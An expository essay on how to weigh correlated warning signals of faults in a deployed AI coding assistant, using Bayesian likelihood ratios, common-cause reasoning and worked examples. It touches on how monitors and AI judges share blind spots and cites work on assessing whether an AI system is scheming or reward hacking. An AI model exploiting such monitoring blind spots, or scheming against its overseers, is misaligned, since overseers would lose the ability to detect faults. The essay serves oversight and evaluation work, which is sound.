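# Counting correlated signals of AI misbehaviour that share a common cause

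## What makes several warning signs independent evidence?

Companies that run AI systems learn of problems from benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test questions), messages that users send to the company, and logs (automatic records of what the software did). A signal is an observation from any of these sources that may indicate misbehaviour. A fault is whatever makes the system behave badly, such as a software bug, a changed setting or a disposition that the model picked up in training. Signals of one fault tend to arrive together, so somebody has to decide how much more evidence three signals provide than one. Philosophers and statisticians developed the tools for this problem long before language models existed, mostly under the name of independent evidence.

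Suppose a company's coding assistant scores four points below normal on its weekly benchmark on Monday. By Wednesday, complaints are arriving at three times their normal rate. On Friday, an engineer notices that an unusual number of replies in the logs break off mid-sentence. One colleague argues that three warnings in a week make it nearly certain that something is wrong. Another replies that all three probably have the same cause, so the company has only one warning. The second colleague may well be right that the warnings share a cause but wrong to count them as only one.

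### From one signal to several

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a signal, and in its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the signal comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose that one week in ten contains a fault, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and that the benchmark drops this far in 80% of weeks with a fault and 10% of weeks without one. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9, and the probability of a fault rises from 10% to about 47%.

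Sober argued in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002) that an observation favours one hypothesis over another and cannot confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis without such a rival. He also argued that a hypothesis does not become improbable merely because it makes an observation very improbable. If each of the three signals turns up independently in one fault-free week out of ten, all three will turn up together in one such week out of a thousand. That figure alone does not establish a fault, because rare things happen in ordinary weeks too. It has to be compared with the probability of the same three signals in a week with a fault.

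May the company multiply by 8 again for the complaints, and again for the logs? It may if the signals are conditionally independent: given that there is a fault, learning of one signal does not change the probability of another, and the same holds given that there is no fault. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, wrote this out for two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, and a hypothesis H:

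P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

P(E1 and E2 | not H) = P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | not H)

If both equations hold and each piece of evidence supports H by itself, the likelihood ratios multiply, and the two together support H more than either does alone. In the invented case, where each signal has a ratio of 8, two signals raise the probability of a fault to about 88% and three raise it to about 98%.

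The likelihood ratio is one of several measures of support. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson argued that natural requirements on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of measures. The choice hardly matters here, since Stegenga and Menon proved their result without relying on any one measure.

### Why a common cause does not spoil the evidence

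The second colleague objected that the signals are correlated because one thing causes them all. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach studied this arrangement in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to his common cause principle, when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or an earlier event, the common cause, produces both. The common cause makes each effect more probable. It also "screens off" one effect from the other, which means that once we know whether the cause occurred, learning about the first effect tells us nothing more about the second. For example, a falling barometer and a storm go together because a drop in air pressure precedes both. Once the pressure has dropped, a storm is equally likely whether or not the barometer is broken.

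(Quality-control engineers use the words "common cause variation" for something else altogether, the ordinary background noise of a process that is working as usual.)

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses the same numbers as above. The food is tainted one time in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3% because tainted food makes the illnesses strongly correlated.

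Now suppose both are ill tonight. One illness alone would raise the probability of tainted food from 10% to 47%, and the two together raise it to about 88%. So the second illness counts with its full ratio of 8, even though the two illnesses are correlated.

Signals that the suspected fault produces should correlate. Under Reichenbach's conditions, if a fault raises the probability of two signals and screens one off from the other, the signals must be correlated over the long run. If a company accepted only uncorrelated signals, at most one of them could respond to the fault. A correlation that remains among the weeks without a fault would reduce the signals' joint weight, because they can then agree for some reason unrelated to misbehaviour.

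A correlation between the signals in weeks *with* a fault has the opposite effect. It makes the pair more probable if there is a fault, and so strengthens the case for one. A severe fault is more likely than a mild one to produce both a benchmark drop and a burst of complaints, so knowing only that there is a fault will not completely screen off the two signals from each other. According to the encyclopedia entry, a cause with many possible values may screen off its effects while a cruder yes-or-no version of it does not. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright went further and imagined a factory whose process, once started, makes a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it does. Even if we know the process has started, the two outputs still occur together or not at all. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. A bug that fires at random and leaves two traces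 each time would look much the same to somebody who knew only that the bug was in the code.

The 88% in the theatre troupe example is not certainty, because on some nights both actors are ill for unrelated reasons. Also, Reichenbach's principle lets us infer a common cause of some type from a correlation, which is a pattern over many occasions. Three signals in one week are a single occasion, so the company has to look back over its records to find out whether benchmark drops, complaints and cut-off replies normally occur together.

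### Four causal patterns

How much the signals in the invented case should count depends on how they came about. There are four patterns to consider, and real cases often mix them.

In the simplest case, the fault produces each signal separately. For example, a bug in the serving software, which passes requests to the model and replies back to users, cuts some replies short. The benchmark score falls because some answers are incomplete, users write in because their code stops halfway, and the logs record the missing endings. As with the theatre troupe, the likelihood ratios multiply.

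Two signals provide less evidence together if something other than the fault can set off both. Suppose the replies are fine, but a new log format drops the last line of each stored reply. The benchmark's scoring program then marks the stored replies wrong, and the log monitor flags them as broken. The logging error is a shared error source. Suppose also that, in weeks without a fault, the two signals appear only because of such errors, which occur in one week in ten and always set off both. The probability of seeing both signals without a fault is then 0.1, whereas it would be 0.01 if the signals were independent. The pair's likelihood ratio is about 6.4 instead of 64. This is slightly less than the ratio of 8 for one signal alone, because a real fault sometimes produces one signal without the other and a logging error never does.

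A logging error cannot have caused the complaints, however, because users read their replies on the screen and not in the log. If nothing else ties the complaints to the other two signals, we can still multiply by their ratio of 8, and the three signals together bring the probability of a fault to about 85% instead of 98%.

In a well-known case from biology, a shared source of error went unnoticed for years. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had found a new structure inside *Bacillus* cells. Fitz-James, who in 1960 called such structures mesosomes, preserved the bacteria in several ways, saw the structures through both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to see them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified and tested mesosomes from several species. Most scientists eventually concluded that the structures were artefacts. According to Stegenga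 and Menon, Fitz-James's lines of evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

A hypothesis can still be true when the evidence for it shares a source of error. Stegenga and Menon compare the mesosome case with the 1944 paper in which Avery, MacLeod and McCarty argued that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of pneumococcus bacterium into another. The paper offered six kinds of evidence, from chemical composition to the effect of enzymes. Critics pointed out that all six used the same purified material, which might have contained up to 5% protein without the tests of the day detecting it. The criticism of the evidence was fair, but biologists now accept the conclusion. Similarly, an engineer who finds that two alarms share a broken log has reason to move back towards the prior odds, but not to conclude that the system is healthy.

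A shared assumption is a source of shared error only if it has a real chance of being wrong. All the company's signals depend on computers doing arithmetic correctly, but that is no reason to discount them. Stegenga and Menon make the same allowance for assumptions that are practically certain. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, examined how much sharing a doubtful assumption weakens a case, which depends on how the sources fail. If a benchmark is noisy, running it again is useful because a second low score makes a fluke less likely, but if it is consistently biased, it will repeat the same mistake and a different instrument is worth more. Claveau also found, however, that when independence comes in degrees, more independence does not always give stronger confirmation.

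A copied signal exists because somebody saw another signal. Suppose one user posts a picture of a cut-off reply, the post spreads, and two hundred people write to the company about it without checking their own replies. The fault led to the post, and the post led to the complaints. LessWrong's *Screening off* explains that once the middle link in a chain of this kind is known, the last link provides no additional information about the first. Somebody at the company who has already seen the post should therefore give the two hundred complaints a likelihood ratio of about 1.

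If the company has not seen the post, the complaints are some evidence, but weaker evidence than their number suggests. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give an example in which two friends both predict a storm. A weather report is right 80% of the time, and each friend has some chance of passing a report on wrongly. Starting from 50%, the first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends consulted separate reports and to 76% if both consulted the same one. The second friend still adds evidence when the report is shared, because two people are less likely than one to have garbled it. But even a thousand friends repeating that one report could not raise the probability above 80%, because they can establish only what the report was, and the report is wrong one time in five. Pilditch and colleagues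 note that lay people tend to miss this redundancy when sources share their evidence.

Copying can also happen inside the company. If the engineer went through the logs on Friday *because* of Wednesday's complaints, she was more likely than usual to find an oddity whether or not there was a fault, since logs always contain some. The cut-off replies may be real, but an engineer finding something strange has become more probable in a fault-free week, which lowers the finding's likelihood ratio. Some signals also overlap by definition, such as a benchmark's overall score and its score on programming questions. These scores move together even if neither affects the other, and counting both at full weight counts some of the same answers twice.

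Several faults may also act at once. The company may have made a bad change to the serving software on Sunday and another to the model itself on Tuesday. According to the encyclopedia entry, when effects have two distinct common causes, knowing that one is present does not screen off the effects, which stay correlated because of the other. If the serving bug explains all the signals, they should not rise and fall together across weeks, servers or customers where the bug is equally present. If they still do, something else is probably moving them, which could be a second fault, a shared source of error or just variation in the severity of the first fault. The signals count in full as evidence that the system has at least one fault, but how strongly they support each particular fault depends on what the company knows about the other.

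It is hard to tell these patterns apart using the correlation alone. Pilditch and colleagues show that shared evidence, direct conferring and a shared background, such as two doctors with the same training, can all produce the same agreement among reports. Screening off is not a sure test for a common cause either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that some common causes fail Reichenbach's conditions and that some things that meet them are not common causes. Investigators usually have to intervene, for instance by undoing one change and watching which signals go away.

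### Explaining away

When an observation has two possible causes, finding one can make the other less probable, an effect called "explaining away". Pilditch and colleagues use the standard example of a wet lawn. The sprinkler may have been on, or it may have rained, and the two are unrelated. The wet grass makes both more probable. Learning that it rained then makes the sprinkler less probable again, because the rain is enough to account for the wet grass.

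The same arithmetic applies to the coding assistant. Suppose a serving bug and a bad training change each occur in one week out of ten, independently, and a burst of complaints follows if and only if at least one of them occurs. After a burst, the probability of a serving bug is about 53%. If the company then discovers a bad training change, that probability falls back to 10%, its value before the complaints.

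Finding a training change that could explain the warning signs does not reduce the probability of a serving software fault to zero. Such faults still occur in one week in ten, and the training change did nothing to repair the software. Closing the inquiry at this point would be safe only if a serving fault had been very unlikely from the start. If the training change is too small to produce signals of the size observed, the probability of a serving fault should remain higher than in this example.

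Finding one cause sometimes makes another more likely. Stegenga and Menon describe a patient on two drugs that each help such patients but combine into a lethal toxin. Software changes can combine badly in the same way. Suppose that two changes are each released independently in one week in ten, that together they produce a burst of complaints 80% of the time, and that otherwise a burst occurs in 10% of weeks. After a burst, the probability that the second change was released is about 16%. If the company then finds that the first change was released, that probability rises to about 47%. So before an engineer treats finding one cause as a reason to doubt another, she needs some idea of whether either could produce the burst alone or only both together.

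### Evidence of what?

Whether signals are independent evidence depends on the hypothesis being tested, and coming from different mechanisms is not enough to make them independent. Stegenga and Menon illustrate this with a murder inquiry in which half the suspects come from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond, against 40% of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Each clue alone favours La Jolla by 3 to 2. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together favour suspects from elsewhere by 2 to 1. This happens even though the laboratory methods for hair and blood have nothing important in common. Similarly, logs of slow replies and logs of short replies could each be evidence for a particular bug but together count against it, if that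 bug tends to cause one or the other and seldom both.

"No fault" also needs care because it covers many different situations. For example, a product launch that brings in thousands of inexperienced users may produce complaints and strange log entries when nothing is wrong with the model. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach raised a general version of this difficulty. Even if a hypothesis is false, another hypothesis may explain the agreeing evidence, and then one piece of evidence makes the next more probable. Stegenga and Menon reply that their conditions remain a good account of one kind of independence, but they concede that in typical cases it is unclear whether experimenters can know that the conditions hold. An operations team with a week of alarms will rarely be better able to tell.

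Before counting the signals, the company has to decide what it wants to know. If it wants to know whether anything is wrong, and the serving bug produced each signal through a separate mechanism, then the benchmark drop, the complaints and the log anomaly each count in full, and the second colleague was wrong to count them as one.

For the question of how many faults there are, three signals from one bug are evidence of only one bug. Suppose the signals could come from either one broad fault that can produce all three or three narrow faults that can produce one each. Each fault occurs independently in one week out of ten and, when present, produces each of its signals independently 80% of the time. Once the faults are present, both explanations predict the three signals equally well, but the first requires one rare event and the second requires three in the same week. Ignoring signals that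 appear by chance, the single fault is therefore more likely by about a hundred to one. This advantage comes from the prior odds and would shrink after a large release in which many things changed at once.

The same signals may give almost no help in identifying which fault occurred. A serving bug and a training change might be equally likely to produce each of a lower score, more complaints and more cut-off replies. The likelihood ratio between the two causes is then 1 for every signal, and so is the product of those ratios. Thirty more complaints of the same sort would leave the odds between the causes unchanged. A team with a favourite explanation can easily overlook this, because each new signal does raise the probability of that explanation against "no fault" and feels like progress.

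A more elaborate version of the same mistake is to add a further claim to a supported one. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss this as the problem of irrelevant conjunction. On the simple view that a hypothesis gains support from whatever it predicts, any compatible claim added to it gets "a free confirmational ride". Bayes' rule allows something similar. Cut-off replies raise the probability of a serving bug. If deception would make no difference to how many replies break off, they also raise the probability of "a serving bug *and* a model that has learned to deceive its users" in the same proportion, even if they don't raise the probability of deception itself.

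To choose between a serving bug and a training change, the company needs an observation that is more likely under one than the other. A training change affects every server running the new model, while a serving bug may affect only some of them. Sending the same requests to different servers can therefore favour one cause over the other, and a single such result would do more to identify the cause than another week of complaints.

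## How much should each further signal add?

A hypothetical company finds a fault in its coding assistant in one week out of twenty, so the prior probability of a fault in a given week is 5%. It relies on three automatic signals: a weekly benchmark score, a monitor that searches the logs for broken replies, and a model grader (a language model that scores another model's output). Each signal fires (crosses its alarm threshold) with probability 0.8 in a week with a fault and 0.1 in a week without one, so each has a likelihood ratio of 8, as before.

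If the signals are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. One signal raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 30%, two raise it to 77%, and all three, with a joint ratio of 512, raise it to about 96%.

The joint ratio of 512 comes from dividing 0.512, the probability of all three signals in a week with a fault, by 0.001, their probability in a week without one. The ratio is much more sensitive to errors in the 0.001. If all three signals fire together in 1.1% of fault-free weeks instead of 0.1%, the ratio drops to about 47. Changing the 0.512 by the same one percentage point would move the ratio by only 10.

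### Adding a shared error source

Suppose all three signals rely on stored copies of the assistant's replies. In 8% of weeks, the storage software damages those copies, although the users received good replies. When this shared error source occurs in a fault-free week, it sets off each signal independently with probability 0.9.

The company's records still show each signal firing in 10% of fault-free weeks, so we hold that rate fixed. Damaged copies account for 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 of it. The remaining 0.028 has to come from the 92% of weeks in which the copies are sound, so in those weeks each signal fires with probability 0.028 / 0.92, or about 0.03. The probability of all three signals without a fault is then

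P(all three | no fault) = 0.08 × 0.9³ + 0.92 × 0.03³ ≈ 0.058

Nearly all of this comes from the damaged copies. The joint ratio falls from 512 to 0.512 / 0.058, or about 8.8, and the probability of a fault after three signals is about 32%, compared with 30% after one.

This calculation simplifies by keeping the probability of all three signals under a fault at 0.512. Damaged copies would probably also set off some extra signals in weeks with a fault. But even if they set off all three every time, that probability would rise only to about 0.55, and the joint ratio to about 9.4.

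Studying each signal separately would not reveal the problem, because each still has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a ratio of 8. The table gives the probability of a fault after one, two and three signals, before the company has looked at the others.

| Signals that have fired | Independent signals | Shared error source possible | Shared error source ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 58% |
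| 2 | 77% | 34% | 97% |
| 3 | 96% | 32% | 99.9% |

To see where the evidence went, we can add the signals one at a time. Multiplying is still correct as long as the ratio for each new signal takes account of the signals already in:

joint ratio = LR(first) × LR(second, given the first) × LR(third, given the first two)

The first signal has its full ratio of 8. But if one signal has fired in a fault-free week, there is a 72% chance that the copies are damaged, so the second signal fires with probability 0.66 rather than 0.1. Its ratio is 0.8 / 0.66, or about 1.2. If two signals have fired without a fault, the copies are almost certainly damaged. The third then fires with probability 0.89, so its ratio is 0.8 / 0.89, or about 0.9. Whichever signal the company reads first gets the ratio of 8, so no particular signal is the redundant one.

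Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, worked out conditional ratios of this kind for courtroom testimony. They measured how redundant one event is, given another, as

R = 1 − log LR(second, given the first) / log LR(second alone)

R is 0 if the first event doesn't change the weight of the second, and 1 if it leaves the second with no weight. For the second signal here, R is about 0.9. For the third, it is slightly above 1, outside the range Schum and Martin had in mind, because the third signal now counts slightly *against* a fault.

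People tend not to make this adjustment unprompted. Schum and Martin asked 20 students to weigh the testimony in 12 invented criminal cases. When the students gave a single ratio for each witness, they gave a second witness who repeated the first one's claim about as much weight as the first. The students also estimated the separate probabilities that go into each ratio, and when the researchers combined these by formula, the second witness had between about a sixth and two-thirds of the first one's weight. Nobody knows the correct weights in an invented case, so the experiment shows that the students were inconsistent but not how large their errors were. That inconsistency is still a good reason to write down numbers like the 0.66 and 0.89 above instead of judging three alarms by feel.

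### When agreement becomes suspicious

The third signal's ratio is below 1 because damaged copies set off a signal 90% of the time, while a fault does so 80% of the time. If a fourth signal of the same kind also fired, the probability of a fault would drop to 29%. If all ten of ten signals fired, it would be 17%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied this effect in general in *Too good to be true*. In one of their examples, a Roman pot is equally likely, before any testing, to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test looks for a trace element found in British clay, and its result is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. The probability peaks after five and then falls back towards 50%,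 because a long unbroken run of positives is more typical of a pot with the added element than of an ordinary British one.

They also applied the model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses. Suppose 1% of line-ups are biased so that witnesses pick out the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues point to a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted any defendant whom all its judges condemned.

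A signal that does not fire can therefore raise the probability of a fault. That probability is 32% when all three signals fire, but 48% when the benchmark and the log monitor fire and the model grader does not. A fault fails to set off a given signal one time in five, and damaged copies only one time in ten, so a signal that does not fire makes damaged copies less likely.

This holds only if the error source sets off signals more reliably than the fault does. If a fault set off each signal 95% of the time, a third signal would again count slightly in favour of a fault. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar exception, in which the test still distinguishes British from Italian clay a little in contaminated pots. The probability of a British origin then falls at first but eventually rises back towards certainty.

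### What a check is worth

Suppose an engineer compares the stored copies with what users received and finds them undamaged. In a fault-free week with undamaged copies, each signal fires with probability 0.03, so all three fire together in about three of every hundred thousand weeks. The joint ratio is about 18,000, which raises the probability of a fault from 32% to 99.9%. A fourth signal from the same stored copies would instead have lowered the probability from 32% to 29%.

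The check would have been useful even earlier. After a single signal, finding the copies sound raises the probability of a fault from 30% to 58%, well above the 32% from three signals without a check. If the engineer finds damage after all three signals have fired, the probability falls to about 4%. That is slightly below the 5% prior only because of the simplification about weeks with a fault. Before she looks, there is a 71% chance that she will find damage, assuming that damage is equally common in weeks with and without a fault, so the check is more likely to clear the assistant than to implicate it. Either result would very nearly settle the question.

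Real checks are less reliable than this. If the engineer overlooks damage one time in ten, a clean result leaves the probability of a fault at about 81%. That is far below 99.9%, but far higher than another signal would make it.

Lawyers have long handled evidence like this. Schum, in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (1999), describes his and Jay Kadane's analysis of the case against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, whom a Massachusetts court convicted of murder in 1921. One witness, Peiser, said he had seen Sacco at the scene from a factory window. Another, Wade, would say only that he had seen a man who looked like Sacco. If Peiser was right, Wade's testimony adds nothing, because Sacco's presence guarantees that a man who looked like him was there. But a workmate testified that Peiser had dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. Although this has no direct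 bearing on whether Sacco fired, it reduces the weight of Peiser's testimony and so makes Wade's less redundant.

Schum calls such testimony ancillary evidence, meaning evidence about the strength of other evidence. He and Kadane classed 231 of the 395 items they considered as ancillary. The engineer's comparison is also ancillary. Damaged copies do not make an assistant misbehave, but whether the copies are damaged determines how strong the three signals are as evidence of misbehaviour.

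### The cap on the joint ratio

The fall from 512 to 8.8 follows from a general limit. Let *s* be the probability that the shared error source is present when there is no fault, and let *q* be the probability that it then sets off every one of the signals. All the signals will fire without a fault at least as often as the error source makes them fire, and their probability under a fault cannot exceed 1:

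P(all signals | no fault) ≥ s × q

P(all signals | fault) ≤ 1

joint ratio ≤ 1 / (s × q)

For the three signals above, the cap is 1 / (0.08 × 0.729), or about 17. Replacing the 1 with the actual probability of 0.512 lowers the cap to 8.8, so the example is already almost at its limit.

If the error source always sets off every signal, *q* is 1 and the cap is 1/*s*. With *s* at 8%, the cap is 12.5, however many such signals the company has and however accurate they otherwise are. Together, the signals could raise the probability of a fault from 5% to at most 40%. If the error source sometimes fails to set off a signal, the cap rises as signals are added, but the joint ratio would come near it only if a fault almost always set off all of them.

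To get from 5% to 95%, the company needs a joint ratio of 361. Under the cap, anything that can set off all its signals together must then happen in fewer than one fault-free week out of 361, or about once in seven years. Few companies have run the same alarms on the same software for that long, so most would need some argument other than observation to show that the rate is so low.

The cap does not apply to a signal that the error source cannot affect. Complaints are such a signal here, as they were with the logging error. If they are not otherwise linked to the rest of the signals, their ratio of 8 raises the joint ratio from 8.8 to about 70, and the probability of a fault from 32% to 79%. In this example, no number of additional alarms based on the stored copies could raise the probability that far.

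A doubtful assumption can also be a shared source of error. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, treating them as independent gives far too much confidence. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not the system is scheming, and that if it is wrong, all ten papers will look reassuring either way. The cap then limits their joint ratio in favour of safety to 10.

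Redundant testimony has a different limit, like the one for the friends who all repeated the same weather report. If an innocent Sacco had a one-in-twenty chance of being at the scene anyway, witnesses who merely placed him there could never together provide a ratio above 20. Three monitors that all detect cut-off replies cannot together provide stronger evidence than knowing for certain that replies were cut off. Checking the monitors will not raise this limit, so the company needs evidence about something other than cut-off replies.

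### The effective number of signals

Many signals are measurements, such as a benchmark score, and not simple alarms. Suppose *n* benchmarks each estimate how far the assistant's quality has dropped. Each estimate has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero), and the average correlation between the errors of two benchmarks is *r*. The variance of the mean of the *n* estimates contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

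Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The mean of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of signals, which is the number of independent signals that would carry the same information:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The effective number of signals is *n* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1. Ten signals with an average correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand signals would be worth less than two independent ones.

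In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits for sources with jointly distributed errors, chiefly normal ones. They found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low" and that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly. The formula therefore gives evaluators a reason to doubt that a tenth benchmark of the same sort would add much.

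But the formula applies to averaging noisy measurements with equal variances. When the variances differ, it does not directly give the variance ratio for raw average errors (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). It also does not predict the result of a vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculates that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, but warns that this does not mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

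In one special case, the joint likelihood ratio is exactly the ratio for a single score at the average value, raised to the power of the effective number, *m*. The errors must be normally distributed with equal variances and the same correlation for every pair, whether or not there is a fault, and a fault must lower every score by the same amount. For example, ten scores that would each have a ratio of 8, with a correlation of 0.5, have a joint ratio of about 44, whereas multiplying the ten ratios would give about a billion.

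The three alarms do not meet these conditions. In fault-free weeks their pairwise correlation is about 0.62, which gives an effective number of 1.34. Raising 8 to that power gives a joint ratio of about 16 and a 46% probability of a fault. The correct figures are 8.8 and 32%. The joint ratio depends on how often all three alarms fire at once, which their pairwise correlation does not determine.

An analyst can also take *r* from the wrong data. In the formula, *r* is the correlation between the signals' *errors*. If she calculates the correlation between the signals themselves over all weeks, she will include the harmless correlation that the fault itself produces. In the independent version of the example, that correlation is about 0.2, so the formula would count the three signals as only 2.1.

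### Weighting unequal signals

A plain average is a poor choice if some signals are much noisier than others. The weights that give the smallest variance come from the covariance matrix Σ, a table with each signal's error variance on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. If the weights have to add up to 1, the best ones are

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. When all the variances are equal and every pair has the same correlation, each signal gets a weight of 1/*n* and we are back to the plain average.

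Suppose there are two benchmarks with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. For two signals, the formula reduces to

weight of the first = (4 − 1.6) / (1 + 4 − 2 × 1.6) = 1.33

weight of the second = (1 − 1.6) / (1 + 4 − 2 × 1.6) = −0.33

The second benchmark gets a *negative* weight. If the estimated drop in quality is 4 points on the first benchmark and 7 on the second, the best estimate is 1.33 × 4 − 0.33 × 7 = 3 points, which is lower than both.

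The gap between the two estimates explains this surprising result. Both benchmarks measure the same drop in quality, so the 3-point gap is entirely error. The two errors usually go in the same direction, and the second is usually larger. This might happen if both benchmarks run on an overloaded computer, which affects the second more because its questions are longer. When the second estimate is above the first, the most likely explanation is that something has raised both, and the second by more. On average, the first is then too high by a third of the gap. Subtracting 1 point from the first estimate gives 3. The second benchmark is useful here because it lets us estimate the error in the first.

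The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, slightly lower than that of the first benchmark alone. The plain average has a variance of 2.05, about twice that of the first benchmark alone. Given the two benchmarks' variances, the second benchmark's weight is positive if their correlation is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it.

But negative weights are risky because they rely on an accurate estimate of the correlation. If the correlation is really 0.3, the weights of 1.33 and −0.33 produce a variance of about 1.7, much higher than that of the first benchmark alone. A company with only a few months of scores would probably do better to rule out negative weights, which in this example means using only the first benchmark.

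Even perfect weights cannot remove an error that affects every signal equally. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores of a group of AI judges cannot by themselves reveal an error that all the judges share. If every benchmark falls by 4 points, the assistant may have become 4 points worse, or all the benchmarks may be reading 4 points too low, and the scores are the same in both cases. Comparing the benchmarks reveals only errors on which they differ. To detect a shared error, the company needs evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as the engineer's comparison of stored copies with the replies that users received.

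### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Both the effective number and the covariance matrix are built from pairs of signals. Three signals can nevertheless be dependent when no two of them are. Write 1 for a signal that fires and 0 for one that does not, and suppose that only four outcomes are possible in a fault-free week, each with probability 1/4:

111, 100, 010, 001

Each signal fires half the time, and any two fire together a quarter of the time, as independent signals would. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero, and the effective number is three. But all three fire together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if they were independent. An analyst who relied on the correlations would make the joint ratio twice as large as it should be.

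For example, the first two signals could be independent coin flips and the third an alarm that fires whenever the first two agree. Knowing one signal then doesn't help predict another, but any two determine the third. If the alarm instead fires when the first two disagree, the possible outcomes are 000, 110, 101 and 011. The pairwise correlations are again zero, but the three signals never all fire without a fault, so seeing all three fire would prove that there was one.

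The company's alarms, with their false-alarm rate of 0.1, have the same weakness. Suppose that in its records of fault-free weeks, no two alarms are correlated, so each pair fires together in 1% of those weeks. All three could still fire together in anywhere from 0% to 1% of those weeks. At 1%, the joint ratio is 51 instead of 512, and the probability of a fault is 73% instead of 96%, so the lack of correlation between pairs guarantees only that the probability is at least 73%.

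Real systems show a related discrepancy. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 language models failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen cases are not many, but even the lower end of the confidence interval (3% to 8%) is above the prediction. The paper attributes the excess to a common failure that pairwise statistics do not capture. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same possibility for safety research, where groups of papers could be dependent even if no two of them are correlated.

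The direct remedy is to count how often all the signals fire together in weeks without a fault. But if the three alarms are independent, that will happen about once in a thousand fault-free weeks, and the company would wait nearly twenty years on average to see it once. With ten signals there are 1,024 possible combinations, most of which it will never see. The company will usually have to weigh its signals without knowing how they depend on one another, so it needs methods that remain valid under any dependence.

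## What can be done when the dependence between signals is unknown?

Suppose all three of the company's automatic signals have fired and nobody knows whether they share an error source. The probability of a fault is about 96% if the signals are conditionally independent, and about 30% if they are copies of one another, so that each fires whenever the others do. Other kinds of dependence can make the probability lower than 30% or higher than 96%, so these two figures are not the limits of the possible range.

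### The worst case

The company knows only that each signal fires in 80% of weeks with a fault and in 10% of weeks without one. Each signal is therefore silent in 20% of the weeks with a fault. If no two signals are ever silent in the same week, at least one is silent in 60% of those weeks, and all three fire in the remaining 40%. If the silent weeks overlap, all three fire together more often than that. In weeks without a fault, all three fire together at most 10% of the time, because each fires only 10% of the time.

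P(all three | fault) ≥ 1 − (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4

P(all three | no fault) ≤ 0.1

joint ratio ≥ 0.4 / 0.1 = 4

A ratio of 4 raises the probability of a fault from 5% to only 17%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use the same arithmetic for safety arguments. They treat the doubt about a conclusion as at most the sum of the doubts about its supporting claims, and call this sound but often highly conservative.

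The worst case is plausible. It arises if each signal misses a different kind of fault and damaged copies cause all the false alarms. A company would come close to it if it chose signals that catch faults the others miss, then ran them all on the same stored data.

At the other extreme, the three signals might never all fire without a fault, in which case the probability of a fault when they do would be 100%. The individual rates alone therefore allow any probability from 17% to 100%. Adding more signals of the same kind can push the lower end down further. With four, the joint ratio could be as low as 2. With five, at least one signal might stay silent during every fault, in which case seeing all five fire would prove that there was no fault.

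### Does the range matter?

A range this wide can still be enough to decide whether to act. An action is worth taking if the probability of a fault times the loss the action would prevent exceeds the action's cost, so the threshold probability is the cost divided by that loss.

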